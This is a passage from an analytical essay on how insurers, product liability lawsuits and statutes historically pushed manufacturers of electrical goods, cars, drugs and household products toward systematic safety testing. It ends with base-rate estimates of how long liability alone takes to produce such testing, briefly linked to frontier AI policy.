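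Merrill thought these factory visits were essential. In a 1914 speech (reprinted in Schulte 2012, *Fire Protection History*), he told fire experts that a test on one sample could never be a lasting guide to a factory's whole output. By then his inspectors were working at about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary. For some products, they also retested goods that had been in use for months or years. Manufacturers used a few thousand labels when the service began, about 40 million in 1913, and 50 million a month by 1923.

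The fire insurers sold cover to the owners of buildings and usually not to the makers of lamps and switches, so they influenced manufacturers indirectly. Insurers received the laboratory's bulletins and took its labels into account when judging how risky a building was. Owners who wanted cover on good terms therefore had a reason to choose labelled fittings, which gave manufacturers a reason to submit their products for testing.

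By 1917 the insurers had spent about $250,000 on the laboratory. It then separated from them financially and relied on manufacturers' fees, a dependence that worried the product safety commissioners in 1970. The risk of being sued contributed to the separation by giving the insurers a reason to distance themselves from safety testing. An official of their national board was anxious to keep the board out of disputes such as lawsuits over hose and acetylene equipment.

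Governments adopted the private standards piecemeal. Insurers, engineers and others had agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, and cities began to make it law. The National Fire Protection Association, which Merrill led for a time, used the laboratory's results in its own codes. The federal government adopted the electrical code in its workplace rules in 1971. Federal law still does not generally require a laboratory to approve household appliances, so much of this testing has continued for more than a century without a national statute.

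Underwriters Laboratories' effect on fires is hard to measure. It says it has prevented thousands of deaths and injuries but gives no comparison to support the claim, and the number of electrical fires also depended on how fast electricity spread. It acknowledges that its early work with other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, and fire insurers paid for fire damage. They had no similar reason to look for a lung disease that would appear decades later and that fire policies did not cover.

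### Why insurers of manufacturers did less

*Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) explains that the main kinds of insurance in nineteenth-century America, fire and marine, covered the policyholder's own property. After a fire, the owner did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The insurer paid soon after the loss and could see which kinds of wiring or boiler were costing it money.

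Liability insurance pays when the policyholder owes damages to someone else. It reached the United States from Britain in the 1880s, about twenty years after Hartford began inspecting boilers. Judges had long worried about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. By the late nineteenth century, courts saw that insurers could counter this by charging riskier customers more. Abraham finds that writers on accident law largely neglected the idea for decades because they were more concerned with compensating victims.

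Boiler insurers were already inspecting boilers to protect property when they added cover for deaths and injuries to their policies. Those inspections also protected workers in the building. The case shows that liability cover can accompany inspection, but not that insurers would have started inspecting for liability cover alone.

Insurers of manufacturers' liability have built nothing comparable to Underwriters Laboratories. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2012) identifies seven ways liability insurers can act like regulators, including pricing, research and advice on preventing losses. It explores these in five areas, among them cars, medicine and the legal profession, but does not treat manufacturers' product liability as a separate area. Some insurers surely sent engineers into factories, and much of that work would have stayed private, but a testing organization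 on the scale of Underwriters Laboratories would be hard to miss.

*Insurance*, a 1994 paper published by the National Academies, describes how liability insurers warn manufacturers through premiums and terms of cover, but the evidence from the 1970s that Geistfeld cites suggests that these warnings seldom reached manufacturers.

Manufacturers could also sell their products without insurance. According to a paper from around 1980 held by the Reagan Library, a fifth of the members of the National Machine Tool Builders' Association had no product liability cover, because they could not get or afford it, but still sold machines. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that most people need insurance to buy a house, because lenders insist on it, and to drive a car legally. An insurer can therefore stop a homebuyer or driver by refusing cover, but a toolmaker that was refused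 cover could keep selling, with more to lose and no insurer to inspect it.

A liability insurer can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers have sometimes coached employers on how to avoid discrimination suits instead of how to avoid discrimination. After cyberattacks, some have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden. A fire insurer has much less opportunity to save money this way, because it must pay for a burnt building however good the owner's lawyers are. Harms that appear slowly are also a problem, because by the time people fall ill, the manufacturer may have closed or changed insurers, and a higher premium comes too late to change how it makes the product.

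Scholars disagree about how far to generalise from this. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that private insurers often have better information than government and could do better at encouraging safety. Abraham and Schwarcz reply, according to a University of Virginia School of Law summary of their article, that most of what insurers do is "damage-control". In their view, insurers usually offset some of the carelessness that insurance encourages, without making customers safer than they would have been uninsured. Boilers look like an exception, because owners had put up with explosions for years before anyone offered boiler insurance. Insurance is therefore unlikely to have caused the carelessness that Hartford's inspectors corrected.

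### From the survival cars to published ratings

Car insurers had money and a clear interest in preventing injuries, but their first attempt to change car design failed. From 1951 to 1961, the Liberty Mutual Insurance Company paid for a project, led by its chief engineer, Frank Crandell, to design a car whose occupants could survive a crash at 40 to 50 mph. Albaum reports that Crandell's team produced two prototypes, Survival Cars I and II, from standard production models. The Henry Ford's *Explore Car Safety* describes a concept car that Liberty Mutual built with the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957. It did not run, but it had seat belts, head rests and a padded interior, which are all common now.

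Manufacturers ignored or mocked the prototypes, and insurers gave up on car design for the next decade. Liberty Mutual had little power over the manufacturers because it insured drivers, and it could hardly turn away everyone with an ordinary Ford or Chevrolet when its competitors would insure them. Much of the savings from safer interiors would also have gone to other insurers, since a driver's liability policy pays for injuries to other people, many of them in other cars.

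Insurers later dealt with both problems by acting together and appealing to car buyers. They jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), so no single company pays for research that benefits the rest. In 1995 the institute began rating cars in a 40 mph crash in which only one side of the car's front hit the barrier, concentrating the force there. The government was then publishing results from full-width crashes. The institute could not ban badly rated cars, but buyers could see the ratings and manufacturers wanted good ones. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Safety in auto design* cites a 2002 newspaper article listing many design changes that followed work by the institute and the federal agency. Insurers also charged more for models with high accident rates.

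In 2012 the institute added a harder test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hit the barrier. Only three of the first eleven models did well. Manufacturers improved their cars, but some strengthened mainly the driver's side. The institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that protected drivers well, and only one protected the passenger equally well. The institute therefore began rating that side too.

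Trout credits car insurers with developing crash tests long before the federal agency did, which gives them too much credit. Liberty Mutual paid for crash research in the early 1950s, but GM had already begun its own tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 1995 ratings came sixteen years after the government first published crash results and nearly thirty years after the 1966 Act. The institute's ratings did measure dangers that the government's tests missed. Trout also cites research linking the institute's headlight ratings to nighttime crash rates, which suggests that a good rating reflects some real safety.

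### When insurers have reason to test

Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn within a few years whether its inspections were worth the cost. Insurers tend to start covering a new risk by selling small policies with many exclusions, then learn about the danger from claims, as they did with cyberattacks. They cannot learn this way about a disaster that may happen once in fifty years.

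The causes also have to be measurable. An inspector could find a corroded plate with a hammer, and an engineer could show how quickly a light bulb set fire to a paper lampshade. Insurers have had more trouble with sabotage and computer crime, because attackers change their methods once a defence works.

The number of insurers matters too. Hartford had the American market to itself for 17 years, so it kept most of the savings from its inspections. The fire insurers shared the cost of testing through their associations. Car insurers made little progress on crash-safety design until they also shared the cost of testing.

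Finally, the threat to refuse cover has to be effective. It was effective at the Chicago fair, because the organisers could not easily open without insurance, but it was not effective with the railways or the toolmakers.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers can do the most good where accidents are rare and catastrophic, because a single claim could ruin an insurer. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, which is some evidence for this view. But insurers do not readily take on such risks. They would not cover the first nuclear power plants, and they stopped offering affordable terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases they assessed the dangers seriously only after the government intervened to get them to provide cover, and Trout expects that frontier AI would need a similar law.

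## How much safety has liability added where it was strong?

Liability insurers rarely pressed manufacturers to test, but from the 1970s the courts put much more pressure on manufacturers directly. Most states adopted strict liability. *Overview and Perspectives* (Jones and Hunziker, 1994) cites a Justice Department figure showing that product liability cases, excluding those over asbestos, rose fivefold between 1975 and 1985. Researchers also compared the size of product liability awards in two places between the early 1960s and the early 1980s. After adjusting for inflation, awards tripled in one and grew elevenfold in the other.

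If paying damages makes manufacturers look harder for dangers, accident rates should have fallen faster when liability was strong. Researchers looked for this faster fall in five studies and did not find it. Their results are good evidence that liability did not transform product safety, but the studies could easily have missed an effect that saved hundreds of lives a year.

### Accident rates while lawsuits multiplied

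Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* summarises the five studies. George Priest, a law professor, examined broad accident statistics. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin separately studied small private aircraft, John Graham studied motor vehicles, and Richard Manning studied the DPT vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus.

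| Study | Subject and period | Growth in liability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priest (1988) | Accidents in general, 1970s and 1980s | Wider legal rules and many more suits | No discernible effect on accident rates |
| Martin (1991) | Small aircraft, 1950–89 | Manufacturers' liability and defence costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate fell more slowly after 1970 than before |
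| Craig (1991) | Small aircraft, 1970s and 1980s | Liability cost per death rose from about $17,000 in 1977 to $223,600 in 1985 | No sign that litigation had helped |
| Graham (1991) | Motor vehicles, 1950–88 | More suits over crashworthiness | No detectable effect on the death rate |
| Manning (1994) | DPT vaccine, 1978–87 | Suits rose from about 2 a year to 217 a year | Essentially the same vaccine throughout |

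Small aircraft look like the clearest case of strong liability failing to add safety. Martin fitted one trend line to the fatal accident rate for 1950 to 1969, before manufacturers faced strict liability, and another for 1970 to 1989. The rate fell much more steeply in the earlier period. But a rate is usually harder to lower once it has already dropped a long way. Aircraft also stay in use for decades, so even a much safer new model would have changed the overall rate slowly.

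Liability may have made that delay worse. Nelson and Drews, in a 2008 study that Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that strict liability increased the accident rate because it reduced sales of new aircraft and left people flying older, more dangerous ones. That is a serious harm, but manufacturers may still have made their new aircraft safer.

The vaccine could have been made differently. Japan introduced a version with purified pertussis components in 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. The lawsuits were a poor guide to what needed fixing, because many blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage, a link that later research did not support. A manufacturer also needed new trials and government approval before it could sell a different vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a federal compensation scheme that took over most of the claims, so nobody can know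 whether another decade of lawsuits would have changed the product.

Graham's more sophisticated study of motor vehicles used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, and identified federal regulation as a main reason for the fall in deaths. More liability was associated with slightly more deaths, but the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. Graham concluded that any benefit was "too small and subtle to be detected" in national figures. The measure of liability was crude. As Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) point out in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, it was a count of crashworthiness cases from a legal database. Such databases usually omit suits that settle quietly, however much the suits worry the manufacturer.

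### Why accident totals can hide an effect

A national total can hide hundreds of prevented deaths a year. The National Commission put deaths connected with household products at 30,000 a year. If better products could prevent 15 per cent of them, the middle of its chairman's range, and lawsuits achieved a fifth of that, deaths would fall by 3 per cent, or 900 a year. Spread over fifteen years, that would be an extra drop of 0.2 per cent a year, which nobody would notice. Priest's categories were even less precise, because they included accidents that had nothing to do with a product.

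Accident rates were also falling for other reasons. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) reports that American road deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008. Most of the causes of that decline had nothing to do with courts, and several changed at the same time as liability law. For example, the first federal car standards took effect in 1968, the year of *Larsen*. More accidents can also lead to more lawsuits, which could make liability look useless or harmful even if it improved safety somewhat.

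Researchers would ideally compare manufacturers who faced strict liability with similar ones who did not. Comparing American states that adopted it at different times is a poor substitute, because a change in one state's law has little effect on the products sold there. Carmakers, for example, do not design a separate car for each state. Richard Higgins compared states in 1978 and got the odd result that product liability reduced deaths from home accidents where people had less education and increased them where people had more. Goldberg and Zipursky object that Higgins counted all fatal home accidents, whether or not a product was involved.

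Paul Rubin, the critic of the CPSC, and Joanna Shepherd compared states again in 2007. They found that limits on lawsuits were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting motor vehicle deaths. They attribute this to liability raising the price of goods and services that make people safer, so that people buy less of them. But the limits included caps on damages for pain and suffering, which affect doctors as well as manufacturers, so the study is better evidence about the overall effect of lawsuits on accidental deaths than about whether lawsuits make manufacturers more careful.

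Viscusi made a fairer comparison for chemical plants, since each plant operates in a single state. Viscusi found no significant difference between states that allow punitive damages and states that do not in chemical accidents, toxic releases or several other risks. This suggests that punitive damages add little to safety, but it does not show what would happen if companies paid no damages at all.

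Polinsky and Shavell accept that Priest could have missed a small decline in accidents caused by products, but say that a large one should have been visible unless such accidents were rare. They are right, and their point is evidence against the claim that liability produced most of the improvement in American product safety. The studies are still consistent with a modest effect.

### Liability was never necessary, but it was sometimes enough

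Graham also studied five safety problems in detail, which avoids some of the trouble with national totals. These were the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. For each, Graham asked whether liability had been necessary for the improvements that followed, sufficient for them, a contributing factor, or insignificant.

Graham found that liability contributed to safety changes in most cases. It seemed to bring some changes sooner, and occasionally it may have been enough to produce them on its own. But he never found it necessary, because other pressures would eventually have produced the same changes. Manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation, though press coverage of lawsuits could add to those fears.

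When several causes push the same way, as they did with the Ford Pinto, one can be sufficient without being necessary. Ford put the fuel tank of this small car behind the rear axle, where a rear-end crash could rupture it. After press reports of people burning to death, the federal safety agency opened an investigation. Ford changed the design of the 1977 models, the first that had to pass the fuel leak test in rear crashes. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who had survived a Pinto fire, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. In May the agency announced an initial finding that the older cars were defective, and in June Ford recalled them.

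Polinsky and Shavell suggest that Ford modified the older cars for reasons other than liability, since a court could have treated the repair as an admission of guilt. That is possible, but Ford had just lost a verdict and also had reason to fear the next jury if it left the cars alone. The verdict, the agency's finding and the bad publicity came within months of each other, so we cannot tell from the timing which of them led Ford to act, and any one might have been enough.

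The "eventually" in Graham's conclusion could include years of delay. If lawsuits brought about a repair three years before regulators would have forced it, they were unnecessary in Graham's sense, but they still saved the people who would have died in those three years. Graham's judgments also rest on a guess about what would have happened without the suits. By the same test, regulation might well have been unnecessary in some cases too.

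Most of these problems came to light in vehicles that people were already driving. Lawsuits helped get known dangers fixed, but they had not led carmakers to find those dangers before sale, even though the companies had had crash laboratories for years.

Graham recommended making cars safer through better information for buyers and stronger federal regulation. Graham also wanted to give manufacturers a defence in court if they promptly corrected a design defect, and to ban confidential settlements so that the public would hear about dangers sooner.

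### What managers heard from the courts

Companies had reason to notice lawsuits. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability suits and found that a manufacturer's share price fell relative to those of similar firms when the manufacturer lost a suit. The price also fell when newspapers reported that a suit was pending.

The best early evidence on how companies responded comes from George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed product safety officials for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* in 1983. Goldberg and Zipursky summarise the main finding, that liability influenced design more than regulation or concern for reputation did. If so, the national statistics did not capture all of liability's effect. But *Corporate Behavior and the Social Efficiency of Tort Law* (Siliciano, 1987) reports that Eads and Reuter also described liability as "an extremely vague signal". Companies knew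 that unsafe products could cost them a lot, but the courts gave them little idea of what to change.

The interviews covered only nine firms, which were "generally recognized as leaders in the safety field". Such firms probably paid more attention to liability than most. Eads and Reuter said that no data existed to measure how much safer consumer goods had become because of changes in law or regulation, so their evidence covers liability's influence on firms' decisions but not its effect on injuries.

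*Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry* (Babcock, 1994) gives the opposite ranking. Babcock, a lawyer at General Motors, wrote that federal rules affected engineers designing a car far more than lawsuits did. To show why, Babcock imagined six trials over the position of one model's fuel tank. Some plaintiffs argue that the tank should have been on the left, others on the right, and others that either side would have been safer than the rear. Each argument wins once and loses once, and no jury gives reasons. An engineer cannot design a tank from those verdicts, which was also Hoenig's complaint, but can design one to meet a federal standard.

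Babcock had an obvious interest in playing down lawsuits against General Motors, but the point about verdicts agrees with what Eads and Reuter heard. The disagreement over whether regulation or liability mattered more may come partly from differences between the products. By 1994 the federal car safety standards ran to almost 400 pages, and companies had programmes to make sure that new models complied. Most household goods had no such standard, so manufacturers of ladders or kitchen equipment had less to guide them besides the fear of being sued.

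Two surveys by the Conference Board, a business research group, produced conflicting results. In the late 1980s it surveyed corporate risk managers and found that product liability had relatively little effect on their companies. A year later it surveyed 500 chief executives and found the opposite, as Jones and Hunziker report. Risk managers may have known more about the actual costs, but chief executives decided which products to drop or never launch. Chief executives were also campaigning for limits on lawsuits, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

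Liability probably gave safety staff more influence and larger budgets, but the evidence is too thin to say that it was the reason companies set up testing departments or hired those staff. Parke-Davis and General Motors began testing their products when people could already sue them but rarely did so over a design. Safety engineering programmes were still rare in 1970, yet by 1983 Eads and Reuter could interview product safety officials at nine large companies. Lawsuits had multiplied in between, but Congress had also created the CPSC, and the federal car safety agency was issuing recalls.

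### Criticism that engineers did not write down

Engineers have described worries similar to those of the imaginary heater firm that declined a free test. In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, Castaing, a car engineer, gives the example of an engineer who thinks of a better antilock brake, one that pulses 20 times a second instead of five. The company wants the idea on paper so that others can work on it, but if someone later sues over the existing brakes, the proposal could become evidence that the company knew they were deficient. Castaing wrote that this fear discouraged honest criticism of current designs. It could also delay improvements, because a jury might take a quick change as an admission that the old design was faulty.

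Jones and Hunziker heard the same complaint from other car engineers. An engineer in the small aircraft industry told them that preparing documents for lawsuits sometimes took 20 per cent of engineering staff time. These anecdotes come from people in industries that wanted fewer lawsuits, and none includes an example of a danger that went uncorrected because nobody dared to describe it. But the incentive is real, and a safety test is much less useful if the people who run it are afraid to write down what they found.

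Castaing also pointed out that in 1992 Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability cases in the United States, while Ford of Europe faced one. But European companies such as Volvo and Mercedes had the strongest reputations for safety. This is a good argument that innovation in car safety doesn't depend on lawsuits in a carmaker's home country. It is a weaker argument that American lawsuits did no good, because Volvo and Mercedes also sold cars in the United States and could be sued there.

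Viscusi argues that juries punish companies for the kind of analysis that regulators do routinely. Ford's calculation that a safer fuel system would cost more than it was worth, made in response to a proposed federal rule, badly hurt the company in the Pinto affair. In a later case over a minivan door latch, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler, which had calculated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. An appeals court threw out the award. In an experiment, mock jurors still imposed punitive damages on a company that had used the federal agency's own method and a generous value for each life saved.

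Some of those jurors may simply have thought a company that knows about a deadly fault should fix it for 50 cents. But a manager who reads about such verdicts could conclude that it is safer not to do the calculation. A company can respond by fixing more faults or by studying fewer, and the accident statistics cannot show which response was more common.

### New products

Testing often begins while a product is still in development, so liability's effect on research matters as well. In two studies in the early 1990s, Viscusi and Michael Moore compared industries and found that companies spent more on research and development as liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, but less when those costs were very high. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, finds the increase plausible, since a company that expects to pay for injuries may spend money on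 preventing them. Only eleven industry groups had very high liability costs, including one that contained asbestos manufacturers and another that made battery acid and fireworks.

This is the most encouraging statistical evidence for liability, but research spending is only loosely connected with safety testing. A company might spend the money on a safer design or an unrelated product. Viscusi also warns that it is hard to tell cause from effect.

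Where liability costs became very high, some companies withdrew. The chemical company DuPont decided to stop supplying materials for medical implants unless it helped design the device and controlled how the material was used. A few cents' worth of plastic could otherwise draw it into an enormous lawsuit. Jones and Hunziker report that DuPont also expected to do little further research on such materials. Withdrawing prevents injuries from the company's product, but patients who need an implant may be worse off.

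Viscusi and Moore found that industries with many patents had higher liability costs relative to sales, and Viscusi infers that courts dislike new technology. Another possible explanation is that new products are more dangerous, or at least harder to make safe. An experiment with state judges gives Viscusi's interpretation some support. The judges chose which of two drugs for medical scans a company should market. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but its risk could be anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57 per cent of the judges chose the old one, and some explained that a company gets less blame for a familiar risk.

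A company that expects this attitude has reason to test a new product until its risks are known, but also to keep selling the old one.

### The argument over whether liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell used the null results to argue that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products. In their view, liability should get credit only for the safety it adds to what customers and regulators already demand. Carmakers, for instance, fitted electronic stability control to many models before any rule required it, because buyers wanted it. Polinsky and Shavell weighed this uncertain benefit against the cost of the legal system, in which, on average, more than a dollar goes to legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

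Goldberg and Zipursky replied that the five studies do not show how much safety liability has added. Courts had allowed negligence claims against manufacturers for decades before strict liability, so a study that compares the 1980s with the 1960s measures the effect of more liability. None of the studies measured how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Goldberg and Zipursky also objected that Polinsky and Shavell treated regulators and the press as if they worked independently of lawsuits. Journalists and officials sometimes learn of a danger because a plaintiff's lawyer has found it. Learning of it some other way can take years, as with the Firestone tyres that probably killed several hundred people before a recall.

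Polinsky and Shavell replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010) that if negligence law had made companies much more careful, a stricter rule should have made them somewhat more careful still and affected accident rates. That does not follow if companies had already taken the most important precautions. Many scholars also think the test for a defective design is close to negligence, in which case the law on designs changed less in the 1960s than the term "strict liability" suggests. Polinsky and Shavell's objection to how their critics used Graham is stronger. Goldberg and Zipursky quoted the passages in which liability contributed to safety or hastened it, but left out Graham's finding that it was never necessary.

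The two sides also disagree about how well markets work. Hylton (2013) argues that product liability deals mainly with products that have obvious benefits and hidden risks, for which the market is likely to fail. This helps explain why aircraft are a poor guide to other goods, since a pilot has every reason to study a plane's safety record, while parents could not see the lead in a toy train's paint.

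Trial lawyers make much larger claims. In the speech *Manufacturer Responsibility*, Leesfield (1999) told fellow trial lawyers in Washington State that product liability cases saved 6,000 lives a year and had forced manufacturers to make safer products, "from children's sleepwear to medical implants". The speech was advocacy, and Leesfield added that such cases were good for the lawyers' own firms. The sleepwear example is doubtful, because a federal flammability standard for young children's sleepwear took effect in 1972. Saving 6,000 lives a year should also have left some trace in the accident studies, unless the effect was spread very thinly across many products.

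Polinsky and Shavell concede that it is "undoubtedly true" that liability would add more to safety if there were no regulation. Aircraft, cars and vaccines were among the most heavily regulated products in the country during the years the researchers studied, so the results are weak evidence of what lawsuits would do where no regulator had acted.

They also consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm. A firm that injures its own customers may lose sales. But when an oil spill ruins fishermen's waters or a chemical explosion damages people's homes, the victims are not its customers, so the firm has less to fear from them unless they can sue.

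## What base rate do the three histories support?

The accident studies are little help in estimating how soon lawsuits alone would have led manufacturers to test. The dates in the three histories provide another estimate, a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. If people could sue manufacturers for decades and systematic testing still did not follow, the wait for testing of a new kind of product is probably long too.

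| Step | Cars | Drugs | Household products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest workable liability | 1916 | 1852 for a mislabelled poison; 1916 more generally | 1916 |
| Strong liability | 1963; 1968 for crash protection | 1963 | 1963 |
| First voluntary tests | 1934 | 1890s | 1894 |
| Disaster or campaign | Corvair and Nader, 1965–66 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | National Commission, 1968–70 |
| Statute | 1966 | 1938 | 1972 |
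| Binding test | 1968 for steering columns; 1987 with dummies | 1938 for safety; 1970 for the design of trials | First standards by 1977; outside tests of children's products from 2008 |
| Years from 1916 to statute | 50 | 22 | 56 |
| Years from 1963 to statute | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The lag depends almost entirely on the starting date. The car safety Act came 50 years after *MacPherson* but only three years after *Greenman*, and two years before *Larsen* let people sue over poor crash protection. For drugs, the statute came 25 years before *Greenman*, so strong liability had no time to work.

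Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced the same problem when estimating how soon AI might match human abilities. He had to choose a "regime start-time", the date from which failures count. Failures before that date should be very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. He mainly used 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, but also tried 2000.

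Davidson's test supports 1916 as a reasonable start date for liability in general, but until the 1960s injured people usually had to prove negligence, and lawyers rarely challenged a product's design. The failure of lawsuits to produce crash tests in 1930 is therefore weak evidence of what they might have done in 1970. For strong liability, 1963 is a better start date, though still early, because many states adopted strict liability only later.

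### Why nobody saw what liability would do alone

Household products are a censored case, as cars and drugs are. In each case, Congress passed a statute before liability had produced safety testing. The three histories therefore show that liability had not produced testing by then, but not how long it would have taken to do so.

After 50 years, most of them under a weak form of the law, liability had not produced systematic crash testing. We can't treat 50 years as the time it took, or conclude that it failed. But incomplete cases like this one are still evidence against the idea that liability usually produces testing quickly, just as a bulb that has lasted 50 hours is unlikely to be of a type that usually fails within five.

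### The arithmetic

Suppose that a field under liability has the same chance of arriving at systematic testing in every year, at a rate of λ per year. The probability that it goes T years without doing so is

e^(−λT)

Counting from 1916, the three fields went 50, 22 and 56 years without an arrival, a total of 128 years. The highest rate λ reasonably compatible with this record is the one that gives 128 empty years a 5 per cent probability. That rate is almost exactly 3/128, or 2.3 per cent a year. The average wait at a constant rate is 1/λ, so it would be at least 43 years.

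Counting from 1963 gives 3, 0 and 9 years, or 12 in total. The upper limit on the rate is then 3/12, or 25 per cent a year, and the average wait is at least four years. Starting the count 47 years later cuts the minimum average wait by a factor of ten.

Doctors use the same shortcut to estimate the risk of complications that have not yet happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, but only for more than 30 patients. Twelve years falls below that limit, but an exact calculation that treats each year as one trial gives 22 per cent instead of 25, so the shortcut is not the main problem.

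Treating an upper limit as an estimate is a bigger problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate this with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the seemingly cautious upper limit of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder. A best estimate of the rate, which also used what experts knew about the test, gives 5.3 per cent, about three times as high.

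The limit of 3/128 can mislead in the same way. It is the fastest rate reasonably consistent with the 128 years, so it gives the shortest plausible wait for testing. That makes it safe to use when arguing that liability is slow, but not when deciding whether lawsuits will bring testing in time.

For an actual estimate, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, offer a simple formula. If an event has not happened in T years, the chance that it will also not happen in the next t years is

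1 / (1 + t/T)

The formula adapts Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how we divide the time. After ten years without an earthquake, it gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade if we count the past as one ten-year trial, but 11 in 21 if we count ten one-year trials. Sevilla and Erdil's version avoids this problem and gives an even chance that the wait will exceed T. For a new field with the same rate as the old ones, the median wait is therefore 128 years counting from 1916, or 12 years counting from 1963.

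The table applies both methods to several ways of counting. The last column is the chance that a new field would reach systematic testing within ten years through liability alone.

| Way of counting | Years without an arrival | Upper limit per year | Minimum average wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1916, but from 1852 for drugs | 192 | 1.6% | 64 years | 5% |
| From 1916 | 128 | 2.3% | 43 years | 7% |
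| From 1916, each calendar year counted once | 56 | 5.4% | 19 years | 15% |
| From 1963, with 30 years for toys and cribs | 33 | 9.1% | 11 years | 23% |
| From 1963 | 12 | 25% | 4 years | 45% |

One row counts each calendar year only once because the three fields were not independent. They shared the same courts and Congress, and whatever held liability back in one probably held it back in the others. Adding their years together therefore exaggerates how much we have observed.

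The row for toys and cribs uses the roughly 30 years before the 2008 law, the longest available trial of strong liability. A weak federal agency was also active, so the period doesn't show the effect of liability alone. But if strong liability usually produces reliable testing within a few years, it is hard to explain why these products still lacked it after about 30.

The 45 per cent in the last row is unreliable. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula performs badly when observation has been short and there was already reason to expect a long wait, because the imaginary success then counts for more than the evidence. Davidson's method lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is one in 20, the chance of success in the next ten years is 24 per cent after twelve years without a success. If it is one in 100, the figure is 8 per cent. After 128 years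 without a success, the same two starting points give 6 and 4 per cent. Using the longer period makes the estimate less sensitive to the forecaster's choice, but the law was different for most of those years.

### Doubtful assumptions

The rate was almost certainly not constant. Lawyers had to learn how to question engineers and find experts, and each successful case made the next one easier. Davidson faced a similar issue with AI research and tried counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, which raised his estimates two- to fourfold. The equivalent here would be to count lawsuits. The hundred or so suits over the Corvair drew national attention in the 1960s. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that Americans filed nearly 79,000 product liability cases in 2006. Measured in lawsuits, most of the experience of liability came after all three statutes, and very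 little of it came between 1916 and 1963.

This is the best argument against treating the 128 years as proof that liability is slow. Events after the statutes give it some support. Mashaw and Harfst find that since about 2000, federal car safety rules have mostly required technologies that manufacturers were already installing or planning to install. Market pressure and the risk of lawsuits might have made many of these nearly universal without a rule. But by then carmakers also faced recalls and published crash ratings, and a company can install a safety device without systematically testing every model.

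The calculation also treats testing as either present or absent. GM was crashing cars into barriers 18 years after *MacPherson*, and drug companies were testing on animals before that ruling. The count is zero because it requires tests of every new model. Counting any regular testing by a leading firm would produce arrivals in all three fields. The stricter definition suits this question, since the danger can easily be in a model that the company chose not to test. But it gives liability no credit for partial progress, some of which may have saved lives.

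Censored cases can also bias the estimate when the reason for stopping is related to how long the wait would have been. Congress may step in where lawsuits are plainly failing, as it did after the elixir deaths, and then the true waits were probably longer than the formula implies. But lawsuits may also help bring about the statute that ends the observation. The Corvair suits gave Nader material and gave GM a reason to have him followed. If strong liability tends to provoke legislation just as it begins to influence manufacturers, we will stop observing too early to see its full effect.

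A reader who gives the Corvair suits full credit for the 1966 Act could count the Act as one arrival. With one arrival in 128 years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 14 per cent chance within ten years, twice the earlier figure. Counting the insurers' electrical laboratory instead would give the same result, although it opened before 1916 and owed more to property insurance than to lawsuits. Moving the start to 1963 changes the result more than either adjustment. Crediting the Corvair suits also changes the question from what lawsuits do alone to what they do when the legislature is ready to act.

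Purchasing requirements, like legislation, could produce safety tests sooner than liability did. According to NHTSA (1981), the federal purchasing agency set tests for collapsible steering columns in the cars it bought before a court had demanded such tests and before a regulator made one compulsory in 1968.

### Were statutes any faster?

A fair comparison has to hold statutes to the same definition, and by that standard they were often slow. The first binding test came two years after the statute for cars, with no delay for drugs and about five years after for household products, an average of a little over two years. But some of those tests were narrow. It took 21 years to get the dummy test for cars, 8 years from the 1962 amendments to get detailed rules on drug trials, and 36 years to get outside testing of children's products, an average of about 22.

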